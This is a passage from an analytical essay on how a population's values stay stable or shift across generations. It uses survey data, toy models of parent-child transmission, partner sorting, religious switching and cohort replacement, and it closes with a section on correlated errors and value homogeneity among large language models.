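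Like the earlier correlations, these figures don't prove influence, since genes, a shared church or children who change their parents' minds could also produce them. The figures for friends could also arise because religious students pick religious friends. The remainder includes the influence of teachers and clergy, whom the survey left out, but also the students' own thinking, careless answers and the influence of friends who never filled in the questionnaire. Randomly assigning pupils to teachers and following the pupils' values would be a much better test of how adults outside the family influence children.

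### Whether it matters who the teacher is

The psychologist Liane Gabora thinks the distinction between parents and other adults has no place in a theory of culture. In *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework* (2018), she argues that "vertical" and "oblique" are biological labels. They describe how organisms are related, but an idea can have any number of sources, and whether those sources are relatives is irrelevant to how the idea develops. She counts a new cultural generation each time somebody expresses an idea, so an idea can go through many generations in a single conversation.

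She is largely right about population stability. In the reshuffled town, the distribution of scores is the same no matter who hands a child the slip of paper. In the extended model, moving weight from the parent to the population average doesn't change how persistent the average is. Stability depends on how many people learn from each source and whether the source reflects what the population already values. A single parent can't move a society's average much because parents usually have few children, and the same is true of an unrelated adult with equally few pupils.

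Kinship still matters in two ways. Pairwise similarity compares children with their own parents, so it is undefined unless parents are distinguished from other adults. Parents also have motives that other adults may lack. In Bisin and Verdier's model, cultural minorities survive because parents care which values their own children adopt and try to influence them, while a randomly chosen adult makes no such effort.

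## Choice of partners, friends and groups

In Bisin and Verdier's model, a child who doesn't take after a parent copies an adult picked at random. But real children rarely meet a random sample of adults, because people choose partners, friends, groups and places that match their values, which is called sorting. A devout mother, for example, probably has a devout husband and devout friends, and sits near other devout families in church. Sorting makes children more like their own parents and can keep a small community distinctive for generations, but it can't stop the average of a whole population from changing.

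### Two parents instead of one

Suppose that the invented town has an average of 50 for tradition, and that each child takes after both parents:

$$\text{child} = 50 + 0.6 \times (\text{average of the parents} - 50) + \text{fresh variation}$$

If people choose partners without regard to tradition, mothers who score 70 have partners who average 50. These couples average 60, and their children average 56. The children keep 6 of their mothers' 20 extra points, so the parent-child correlation is 0.30. If partners' scores correlate at 0.5, the same mothers have partners who average 60, the couples average 65 and the children average 59. The children now have 9 of the 20 points, and the correlation is 0.45. With $m$ for the correlation between partners,

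$$r = 0.6 \times \frac{1+m}{2}$$

Stuhler uses the same formula for social status and gives 0.5 as a typical correlation between spouses' years of schooling. Partners may be more alike than this suggests, because a Swedish study he cites estimated that spouses correlate at about 0.75 in the hidden traits that shape their children's education.

The parent-child correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.45 because each parent's score now better predicts the other's. The rise could be mistaken for greater parental influence, but children still take on 0.6 of their parents' average deviation from the population mean.

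Sorting also widens the population's spread, because similar partners don't cancel out each other's extremes. The variance $s^2$ settles where

$$s^2 = 0.6^2 \times \frac{1+m}{2}\,s^2 + \text{Var(fresh)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s^2 = \frac{\text{Var(fresh)}}{1-0.18\,(1+m)}$$

The denominator is 0.82 when $m$ is 0 and 0.73 when $m$ is 0.5, so if fresh variation stays the same, the variance ends up about 12 percent larger. Most of that increase comes in the first generation, when the variance grows by 9 percent. After that, it barely changes unless the amount of sorting changes again.

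The average stays at 50 throughout. Every parent belongs to one couple, so pairing people differently doesn't change the overall average of the couples' averages, as long as every couple has the same number of children.

| Correlation between partners | Parent-child correlation | Town's average | Town's standard deviation | People above 80, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 50 | 15.0 | 23 |
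| 0.5 | 0.45 | 50 | 15.9 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 50 | 16.4 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 50 | 17.0 | 39 |

*The Home as a Political Fortress* (Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin) cites simulations in which people's preference for like-minded partners divides a population as far as possible within 11 generations. In the two-parent model, by contrast, even perfect matching between partners raises the standard deviation only from 15 to 17. If children kept all of their parents' joint deviation, raising the correlation between partners from 0 to 0.5 would double the variance, and perfect matching would make it grow without limit. But children would then also correlate with each parent at 0.5 or more, which is higher than surveys find for most values.

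### Couples who vote and worship alike

American couples are very similar in politics and have become more so. Iyengar and colleagues compared 430 couples from the 1965 survey of students' parents with 559 couples from a 2015 online panel. The share who supported the same party, or were both Independents, rose from 73.2 to 81.5 percent, counting Independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. Records of 18.6 million couples registered to vote gave a similar figure, 80.5 percent, which suggests that the 2015 result wasn't due to the online panel attracting unusually close couples.

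Couples could agree because they chose each other partly for their politics, or because they grew alike afterwards. Choice seems to have become more important. In 1973, 54 percent of recently married former students from the 1965 survey agreed with their spouses, compared with 74 percent of young couples in the 2014 voter records. The comparison is imperfect because people told interviewers their party in 1973, while the 2014 figure comes from official registrations.

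Iyengar and colleagues also found couples who lived apart in 2014 and together in 2016. The share who agreed rose only from 64.7 percent in 2014 to 67.7 percent in 2016. Some were probably dating in 2014 and may have begun to grow alike before the first record, but moving in together evidently changed few registrations. A shortage of partners from the other party doesn't explain much of the agreement either, because nearly 80 percent of couples agreed even in the most evenly divided postcodes.

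*Religious intermarriage* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74 percent of married Americans have the same religion as their spouse, or that both have none. Random pairing would produce a match in only about 29 percent of couples, judging by the religious mix of married adults. However, the survey records people's current religion, so it doesn't distinguish those who converted to marry from those who chose a partner of their own religion.

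In the Australian study, Tamariz and colleagues found that students' mothers and fathers resembled each other on all eight topics. They also found few links between the mother's parents and the father's parents in religiosity, politics or environmentalism, so they think couples may have grown alike. This is weak evidence for that explanation, because even if spouses correlated at 0.5 from the start and each correlated with their own parents at 0.54, the two sets of grandparents would correlate at only about 0.15. The study had at most 130 pairs of grandmothers, too few to detect such a correlation reliably.

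### Parents who agree with each other

The two-parent model implies that children resemble each parent more closely when the parents are alike. In the voter records, 85.6 percent of children shared their parents' party when the parents agreed, compared with 39.4 percent when they didn't. Much of this gap is arithmetic, because nobody can match two parents who disagree. Iyengar and colleagues also counted the children who matched neither parent, which is more informative. The share was 10.5 percent when parents agreed and 25.4 percent when they disagreed, even though the children of disagreeing parents had two positions they could match.

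In 1965 the two shares were almost equal, at 23.5 and 24.7 percent. Iyengar and colleagues conclude that agreement between parents made no difference then. That may be too strong. Children whose parents disagreed had two positions to match, so if agreement didn't matter, they should have been less likely to match neither parent.

They argue that parents who agree send their children a clearer signal. Children seem to recognize their parents' party better than they used to. In 1965, 26 percent of children in partisan families mistook a Democratic parent for a Republican or the reverse, compared with 4 percent in 2015.

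Even so, greater similarity between spouses can explain only part of the rise in similarity between parents and children. Between 1965 and 2015, the correlation in party identification rose from 0.72 to 0.80 for spouses, and from 0.60 to 0.72 for parents and children. In the two-parent model, the rise for spouses would lift the parent-child correlation only from 0.60 to about 0.63. The rest may come from clearer signals, which the model leaves out, or from parties that differ more visibly.

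Religious couples show a similar pattern. According to Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, 73 percent of Protestant parents with a Protestant spouse pray or read scripture with their children, compared with 40 percent of those who married outside Protestantism. For Catholics the figures are 49 and 33 percent. Mixed marriages may make people less religious, or less religious people may be more willing to marry outside their faith. Religion Unplugged's *How Does Faith Influence Decisions About Marriage And Family?* suggests that the benefit of a consistently religious home is one reason religious groups discourage mixed marriages.

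### Friends and neighbourhoods

People also choose friends with values similar to their own. The Australian students' scores correlated with their friends' at 0.41 for religiosity, 0.29 for environmentalism and 0.24 for politics, though some of this similarity may come from friends influencing each other.

Sorting may also help explain the clustering mentioned earlier, in which students' friends resembled the students' parents and grandparents. For example, Jewish students tended to have both Jewish relatives and Jewish friends. Shared surroundings could produce this pattern, but Tamariz and colleagues also suggest that people choose friends who resemble their families. (Their paper is inconsistent about whether the clustering extended to politics.)

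Some of this clustering would appear even without shared surroundings. In families whose grandparents took part in the study, students' religiosity correlated at 0.49 with their friends' and at 0.43 with their grandparents'. If friends and grandparents had nothing in common except their resemblance to the student, their religiosity would still correlate at about 0.21 (0.49 × 0.43). Only a higher correlation would point to a common background, but the paper reports the statistical significance of the friend-grandparent correlations, not their size.

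Clustering can preserve differences that would otherwise disappear. Suppose the town has two neighbourhoods of 500 people each, with average scores of 35 and 65 and a standard deviation of 10 in both. Every child again has one parent, and the child's score is 0.3 times the parent's score plus 0.7 times the neighbourhood's average, plus fresh variation. The neighbourhood averages stay 30 points apart indefinitely. If the families spread out and children learned from the whole town's average instead of the neighbourhood's, the gap between the two sets of descendants would shrink to 9 points in one generation and about 3 in the next.

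Across the divided town, the parent-child correlation is about 0.78, but within each neighbourhood it is 0.3. Most of the resemblance comes from parents and children living in the same place. The neighbourhoods also keep the town's standard deviation at 18 points, whereas mixing would reduce it to 11 in one generation. So sorting can help preserve a population's diversity, as long as both neighbourhoods keep the same share of its people.

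### Groups that outlast their members

A group can keep its character while members come and go if those who leave fit less well than those who join. Suppose that a church has 100 members with an average devoutness of 70, in a town where the average is 50. Over a year, the members slip a tenth of the way towards the town's average, which brings the church down to 68. Ten lukewarm members who average 40 then stop coming, and ten newcomers who average 60 take their places:

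$$\text{change in average} = \text{share replaced} \times (\text{joiners' average} - \text{leavers' average}) = 0.1 \times (60-40) = 2$$

The church's average is back at 70. The newcomers are less devout than the typical member, but to raise the average they only need to be more devout than the people they replace. If this happens every year, the church can replace most of its members in a decade or two without changing its average.

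The reasons people give for changing religion fit this account. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 8,937 adults. Among those who had kept their childhood religion, 64 percent said that belief in its teachings was an extremely or very important reason. Among those who had left theirs, 46 percent said that having stopped believing was an extremely or very important reason, and 38 percent said this of having gradually drifted away. Among those who had moved to a different religion, 48 percent said that feeling called to the new faith was an important reason for leaving the old one.

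These people are describing past decisions and may have adjusted their memories to fit where they ended up. Alper and colleagues raise this possibility for childhood experiences of religion, which people who stayed remember much more fondly than those who left. Groups also change their members, which may explain part of why half of evangelical Protestants told Pew Research Center that they had become more religious during their lives, while 11 percent said they had become less so. To separate a group's influence from people's choice of group, researchers would have to measure beliefs before people join or leave.

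### Gross and net movement

Gross movement counts everyone who moves in or out of a group, while net movement is the difference between arrivals and departures. *Religious switching* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) measures both, using a survey of 36,908 American adults from 2023-24. In the survey, 35 percent of adults have a different religious identity from the one they grew up with. The figure rises to 49 percent when it includes moves between Protestant families of churches and moves between atheism, agnosticism and "nothing in particular". Neither figure includes people who left and later came back.

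About 30 percent of American adults have left a childhood religion, 20 percent for no religion and 10 percent for another one. Some groups have replaced nearly everyone they lost, while others have replaced far fewer. The table gives each group's numbers as percentages of all American adults.

| | Grew up in the group | Left | Joined | Belong now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostal | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
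| Buddhist | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Nondenominational Protestant | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Baptist | 16.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| Catholic | 30.2 | 12.8 | 1.5 | 18.9 |
| No religion | 12.6 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 29.4 |

Pentecostal churches lost more than half of the people who grew up in them, but almost as many others joined, so switching had little effect on their total size. Catholicism lost 8.4 people for each one it gained, and the group with no religion gained 5.9 for each one it lost, as part of a broader decline in religion.

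Pew Research Center describes movement into and out of non-Christian religions as roughly balanced, with 1.7 percent of adults leaving them and 3.0 percent joining. But 1.8 of those 3.0 points are people who joined a mixed category that includes Unitarians and Wiccans. Without that category, the non-Christian religions would have lost slightly more people than they gained.

Switching groups doesn't by itself change the overall distribution of values. If someone loses their faith at 20 and leaves their church at 25, the country becomes less devout when they are 20. Their departure makes the church smaller and more devout on average, but the country still contains the same people with the same beliefs.

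Balanced switching doesn't guarantee a stable population either, because births, deaths and migration also change each group's share. The Pentecostal share of adults fell from 4.4 percent in 2007 to 3.9 percent in 2023-24, although about as many people switched in as out. The Muslim share rose from 0.4 to 1.2 percent over the same period, also with little net switching. Immigration probably explains much of that rise, since 4 percent of immigrants are Muslim compared with 1 percent of adults born in the United States. Immigration has also partly offset the Catholic Church's losses.

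Differences in family size can move a population's average even if nobody switches. Suppose the town's more traditional neighbourhood grows by a fifth in each generation while the other shrinks by a fifth. The town's average will rise from 50 to 53 after one generation and to 58 after three, although each neighbourhood's average stays the same.

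## How a population's values move even when children resemble their parents

A population's values sometimes change, even though regression toward the average, influence from other adults and sorting can all keep them stable. In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, this view was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question (Kiley and Vaisey 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*).

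Other opinions in the same survey have hardly moved. Nearly everyone thinks extramarital sex is wrong, and Downey, in *Sexual morality*, finds that the share who think so has barely changed in more than 50 years. Opposition to same-sex relations, by contrast, fell by almost 50 percentage points over the last 30 of those years.

### Four kinds of stability

A society's values can be stable in several ways. The average importance people give a value may stay the same, or the spread of their scores around that average may. The values may also keep the same order of importance, or the society may keep its place among other countries.

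*Trends in Value Priorities Across Western Europe* uses European Social Survey data from more than 240,000 respondents to track the average importance of ten values in 12 countries from 2002 to 2020. The importance of tradition and stimulation (a taste for excitement) didn't change significantly. Benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), self-direction and pleasure became slightly more important, while security, conformity, achievement and power became slightly less so.

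The spread of answers can stay nearly the same while the average moves a long way. If a share $p$ of people answer yes to a question, the standard deviation of the answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Newsday reports that 27 percent of American adults supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996, and Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High* reports 71 percent for 2023. The standard deviation was 0.44 in 1996 and 0.45 in 2023, because a minority of about the same size disagreed with the majority in both years.

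Spread can also refer to differences between countries. The World Values Survey asked people in 76 countries the same 40 questions about values at various times between 1981 and 2022. Disagreement grew within some countries and shrank within others, but the countries' averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The standard deviation of those averages rose by 141 percent for acceptance of homosexuality and by 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children. Most of the widening happened in the first five of the survey's seven waves, and then it levelled off.

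A society's ranking of its values can stay the same even if all of them become less important. If the average scores for family, honesty and tradition start at 90, 80 and 70 and each fall by 20 points, their order does not change. But two values with almost equal scores can swap places after a tiny change. Casanova, in *Human Values*, compares 13 European Union countries between 2002 and 2018 and finds a change at the top of the ranking, where solidarity with friends, equality and freedom had stood out. Western European averages moved only a little in that period.

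The ranking of countries can also stay the same through a large change in values, or it can reverse, as these results from the World Values Survey show. The figures for Australia and Pakistan come from each country's first and latest surveys, and those for Canada and Hong Kong come from 2000 and about 2020. Answers about what is justifiable range from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| | Earlier | Later |
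|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in children: Australia | 39% | 18% |
| Obedience is important in children: Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable: Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Divorce is justifiable: Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable: Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable: Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Australia and Pakistan reversed their order on obedience because they moved in opposite directions. Canada and Hong Kong kept their order on homosexuality, although both changed a great deal and the gap between them grew by half.

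Acceptance of homosexuality, divorce and similar choices rose mainly in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed roughly level. Neighbouring countries became more alike. More schooling might eventually narrow the gap between regions, because a study of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, described in LSE (2026), found that more educated people tend to hold values closer to Western ones. But the study compared people with different levels of education, so it doesn't show that a country's values will become more Western as its schools expand.

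### Trust, marriage and church attendance

Trust in government changed more than any other measure in the Michigan study of the class of 1965 and their families. Jennings and colleagues grouped the former students' trust scores into three levels and compared them at ages 18 and 50. Only 16.5 percent of those who had agreed with their parent at 18 were at the same level at 50, compared with 20.9 percent of those who had not agreed. If the distribution of scores had stayed the same, people answering at random would have matched their earlier level at least a third of the time.

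Parents could do little to prevent this. On most topics, parents with steady views were much better at passing them on, but on trust the slope was 0.21 for parents with the steadiest views and 0.18 for those with the least steady. Jennings and colleagues think that events were powerful enough to cancel the parents' influence. Trust is also partly a judgment of the current government, so someone who demanded honesty from politicians in both 1965 and 1997 could have become less trusting without any change in values.

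Support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 percentage points between 1996 and 2023, about one generation. It has since slipped to about 65 percent (560 The Answer, *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows*). Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026, *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*) attribute the fall to Republicans, only 49 percent of whom were in favour even in 2023. Downey also finds a small recent rise in opposition to same-sex relations in the General Social Survey. That survey's marriage question is a less reliable guide to recent years because its wording was changed by accident (Rosenfeld 2023, *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*).

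Americans also attend church less than they did in the 1960s, although in the Michigan study teenagers' attendance followed their parents' even more closely in 1997 than in 1965. The children of regular churchgoers can remain the most regular churchgoers of their own generation while nearly everyone goes less often than their parents did.

### Changed minds and new generations

Public opinion can change because adults change their minds, or because young adults with different views replace people who die. Demographers call the second cohort replacement, a cohort being everyone born in the same period.

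The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives an example of cohort replacement. In 1972, 42 percent of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books, including 55 percent of those aged 45 or over, 37 percent of those aged 27 to 44, and 25 percent of those aged 26 or under. By 2019, only a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, though opinion within each of these cohorts had barely changed. National opinion had shifted mainly because younger cohorts had replaced older ones.

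Replacement is slow because only about 2 percent of the adult population is new each year. If 25 percent of the new adults want a ban, compared with 55 percent of the people who die, support for the ban falls by 0.6 percentage points a year (0.02 × 30). Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.6 points a year. Replacement alone could have caused that rise only if support had been about 80 points higher among new adults than among those who died, every year from 1996. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds.

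Researchers can estimate the contribution of each process from surveys that interview different people each time. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, use a method by the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, which fits the equation

$$\text{support} = a + b_1 \times \text{survey year} + b_2 \times \text{birth year}$$

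The coefficient $b_1$ compares people born in the same year but interviewed at different times, so it measures change within cohorts. The coefficient $b_2$ compares people from different cohorts interviewed at the same time. Suppose that $b_1$ is 1 point per survey year and $b_2$ is 0.5 points per birth year, and that the average respondent's birth year moves forward by 18 years over 20 years of surveys. Changes of mind then add 20 points to support, and replacement adds 9.

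Kranjac and Wagmiller report that earlier studies attributed changes in views on same-sex relationships much more to people changing their minds than to younger cohorts replacing older ones. Keleher and Smith found that both had a substantial effect after 1991. Before then, the share of Americans who thought same-sex relations were always wrong stayed between 70 and 78 percent. Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that the share may have been stable because more tolerant cohorts were entering the population while existing ones became less tolerant.

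### Following the same adults

A cohort's average can also hide changes that cancel out. If a tenth of its members go from supporting same-sex marriage to opposing it, and another tenth do the reverse, the average stays the same. To detect these changes, researchers need panel data, which come from interviewing the same people repeatedly. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2019) argues that they also need such data to learn why people change their minds.

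Even panel data are hard to interpret, because a changed answer may reflect a mistake or a passing mood. To address this, Kiley and Vaisey analyzed answers from people who took the General Social Survey three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two accounts of what happens between interviews. In the first, each person has a settled view, and their answers vary around it without lasting effect. In the second, people update their views, and each change becomes the starting point for the next answer.

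The accounts differ in how well the first two answers predict the last one. If views are settled, the first and second answers are equally good guides. If people update, the second is better because it includes any change since the first. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

$$\text{expected third answer} = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi \times \text{second} + (1-\varphi) \times \text{first}]$$

for 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. The weight $\varphi$ is 0.5 if views are settled and approaches 1 if changes last. The number $\beta$ measures how predictable the answers are overall.

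For example, in three interviews, 2,259 people said whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Between the first two interviews, 257 changed their answer. If these changes were temporary, about half, or 129, should have given the new answer again at the third interview. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, fewer than 1 percent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. Yet $\varphi$ was 0.62 for this question, higher than for three-quarters of the others.

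About 40 percent of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and none showed it in more than 5 percent of people. Where the results differed clearly by age, people under about 30 usually changed more. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that most cultural change probably comes from cohort replacement. Gay rights were an exception, with evidence of lasting change on all six questions.

Confidence in the leaders of the federal executive branch was another exception. In the 2008 to 2012 panel, during which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, $\varphi$ was 0.95. In the 2010 to 2014 panel, all under Obama, it was 0.57. People had good reason to change their answers once the question was about a different president, which supports the suspicion that trust can fall without a change in values.

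In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a model that fits all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. Settled views fitted better in 71 percent of them and updating in 16 percent, with the rest unclear. Updating was most common for religious behaviour, including church attendance, at 50 percent.

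Critics object that four years is too short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six much longer panels and finds lasting changes in adults, though these are small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reaches a similar conclusion from 609 questions in five countries and argues that researchers disagreed because they asked whether people change instead of how much.

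A more serious problem for judging population stability is that $\varphi$ does not change when everyone shifts together. If every adult became 10 points more tolerant between two interviews, the constant $\alpha$ would absorb the change, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. This weakens their claim that opinion on legalising marijuana changed mainly through cohort replacement. Using a later method, they also found updating on marijuana in at least one panel.

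Small changes in individuals can still add up. If 1 percent of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, public opinion would shift by 15 percentage points in 30 years, but it would stay where it was if equal numbers moved each way.

### A small push in one direction

A directional pull can be too weak to notice within a family and still transform a population. In the invented town, scores for tradition average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and children keep 0.3 of their parent's deviation from the average. Suppose that something also adds a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 points, to every child's score in every generation:

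$$\text{child} = \text{old average} + 0.3 \times (\text{parent} - \text{old average}) + 1.5 + \text{fresh variation}$$

Across all families, the parents' deviations and the fresh variation each average out to zero, but the 1.5 points remain. After ten generations the average has risen by 15 points, or one standard deviation. The parent-child correlation is still 0.3, because a shared shift doesn't affect it.

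| Generation | Average | Share above 50 | People above 80, per 1,000 | Parent-child correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50% | 23 | |
| 1 | 51.5 | 54% | 29 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 57.5 | 69% | 67 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 65 | 84% | 159 | 0.3 |

Families would hardly notice a push of 1.5 points, because a parent and child in this town already differ by about 14 points on average. But chance alone would typically move the average of a million people by less than 0.05 points in ten generations.

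If the ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 2.2-point gap between the American students of 1965 and their parents was 0.11 standard deviations, about as large as this push. There is no reason to expect later generations to keep moving in the same direction, but if they did, a difference that looks negligible in one generation would be large after ten.

Views on same-sex marriage moved much faster. If support depends on an underlying attitude that follows a bell curve of constant width, a rise from 27 to 71 percent means the average attitude shifted by about 1.2 standard deviations in a single generation, roughly twelve times the push in the invented town.

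A fixed standard would limit the drift. If children also gave a weight of 0.3 to a scripture or curriculum that stayed at 50, the town's average would level off at 55, where the standard's downward pull of 1.5 points per generation (0.3 × 5) would cancel the upward push.

A population's values also move when slightly more children leave a group than join it. In the table below, each of the three countries starts with equal numbers of religious and secular parents, and the first two columns give the share of children who leave their parents' group.

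| Religious to secular | Secular to religious | Parent-child slope | Religious after 1 generation | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 22% | 18% | 0.60 | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.94 | 48% | 35% | 17% |

A survey of parents and children would give the same slope in the first two countries, although only one of them is stable. The country with a slope of 0.94 ends up changing the most. Where 18 percent of secular families' children become religious, the religious group's losses and gains soon balance, because the number of these children rises as the secular group grows. Where only 1 percent do, losses and gains balance only once five-sixths of the country is secular. Strong family resemblance slows the change, but it also lets the change go further because fewer children of secular families become religious.

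### How much stability the surveys support

Most American attitudes can fairly be said to have "high stability" over a few years. Vaisey and Kiley found that a model with no lasting change in individuals and no change in averages fitted acceptably in 83 percent of the question-and-panel combinations they tested. But if an average moved by 0.1 standard deviations per 30-year generation, it would move only about 0.013 in four years. That is less than the typical sampling error in an average of 2,000 people, so the change could easily go undetected in a short panel.

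Over two decades, the description fits broad values in Western Europe, though most were drifting slightly. The same push would shift values by 0.06 standard deviations between 2002 and 2020. Most researchers would call a shift of that size weak, so the European findings don't rule out a large change over several centuries.

How much a population's values move over half a century depends on the value. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, thinks that most core social and political attitudes are stable, partly because people's views settle in early adulthood and younger cohorts replace older ones slowly. Disapproval of adultery has been stable, but views on interracial marriage, same-sex relations and communist books changed greatly within living memory.

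Broad values may also be more stable than the judgements people base on them. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe how the debate about same-sex marriage shifted from religion and morality to equality and civil rights. Some new supporters may have valued equality just as much before, without applying it to gay couples. A society can therefore value equality as much on average as it did before and still reverse its view of who is entitled to equal treatment.

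None of these surveys covers even two full generations. The General Social Survey began in 1972, the World Values Survey in 1981 and the European Social Survey in 2002. Newer data will extend the record a little. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that the study's interviews started in December 2025.

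## Whether the same stabilising processes would work among AI systems

All of these surveys are about people. A population's values can stay stable partly because children have different parents, teachers and friends, and draw their own conclusions. AI successors, the AI systems that may take over much of the influence humans now have over the future, could instead come from a handful of companies, each running millions of copies of the same model.

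Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it written by humans. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. It is debatable whether these models have values in the way people do, but researchers can ask both the same questions and compare the answers.

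### Deviations that don't cancel

When millions of children deviate from their parents independently, the deviations nearly cancel in the average. Suppose instead that the deviations of any two successors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the sum of $N$ deviations is then $N\sigma^2$, plus $r\sigma^2$ for each of the $N(N-1)$ ways to pick one successor and then another. Dividing by $N^2$ and taking the square root gives

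$$\text{typical wobble of the average} = \sigma\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{N}}$$

Adding successors shrinks the second term but leaves $r$ unchanged. With a million successors, the wobble is 0.001 of the individual spread if $r$ is 0, and about 0.7 if $r$ is 0.5. In the invented town, the average of a million children would typically move by 0.014 points if $r$ is 0, and by 10 points if $r$ is 0.5.

| Correlation between deviations | Wobble with 10 successors | With 1,000 | With 1 million | A million are as steady as |
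|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 1 million independent ones |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |

Human generations aren't fully independent either. If ratings of social groups had a spread of 20 points, a correlation ($r$) of 0.01 or 0.02 would produce about the 2.2-point gap found between American students and their parents in 1965. For copies of one model, $r$ could be close to 1 on any trait that training has fixed, because every copy has the same error.

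Using models from different companies would help only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because certain wrong options would tempt people too, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on the right answer.

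Similar errors can still have large effects. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms ranked people independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation between models' forecasting errors that can't be taken as a direct estimate of $r$. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. But each error is a forecast minus an outcome, and the shared outcome raises the correlation by itself. If 30 percent of the events happened, and two forecasters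 guessed at random with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors would also correlate at 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error.

### How alike the models are

Exam questions and forecasts have right answers, so agreement on them is often desirable. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested values more directly, with 3,000 dilemmas taken from requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four courses of action that reflected different values, such as security or tradition. The researchers calculated how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose actions reflecting each of ten values. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the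 questions, the correlations between pairs ranged from -0.79 to 0.98.

Part of this contrast is due to noise. Most models answered 15,000 questions, but each person answered only about 107, so chance could easily shift a person's share for one value by 3 percentage points. Even so, noise is unlikely to produce strongly negative correlations between people who really have the same priorities.

The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the humans' average profile. So the models' priorities were close to those of the average participant, but they lacked the participants' variety. Similarity between models is therefore not the same as $r$, which measures whether they depart from human values together. For example, a million identical models that matched the human average exactly would preserve that average but none of the variation around it.

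Different AI models can give similar answers even to open-ended requests, which leave more room for variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 requests based on real users' questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

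Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike on this scale. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 in 20 to 32 percent of cases. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, though many rarer metaphors also appeared, mostly in answers that listed several. People have made the river comparison since antiquity, so the models may only be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

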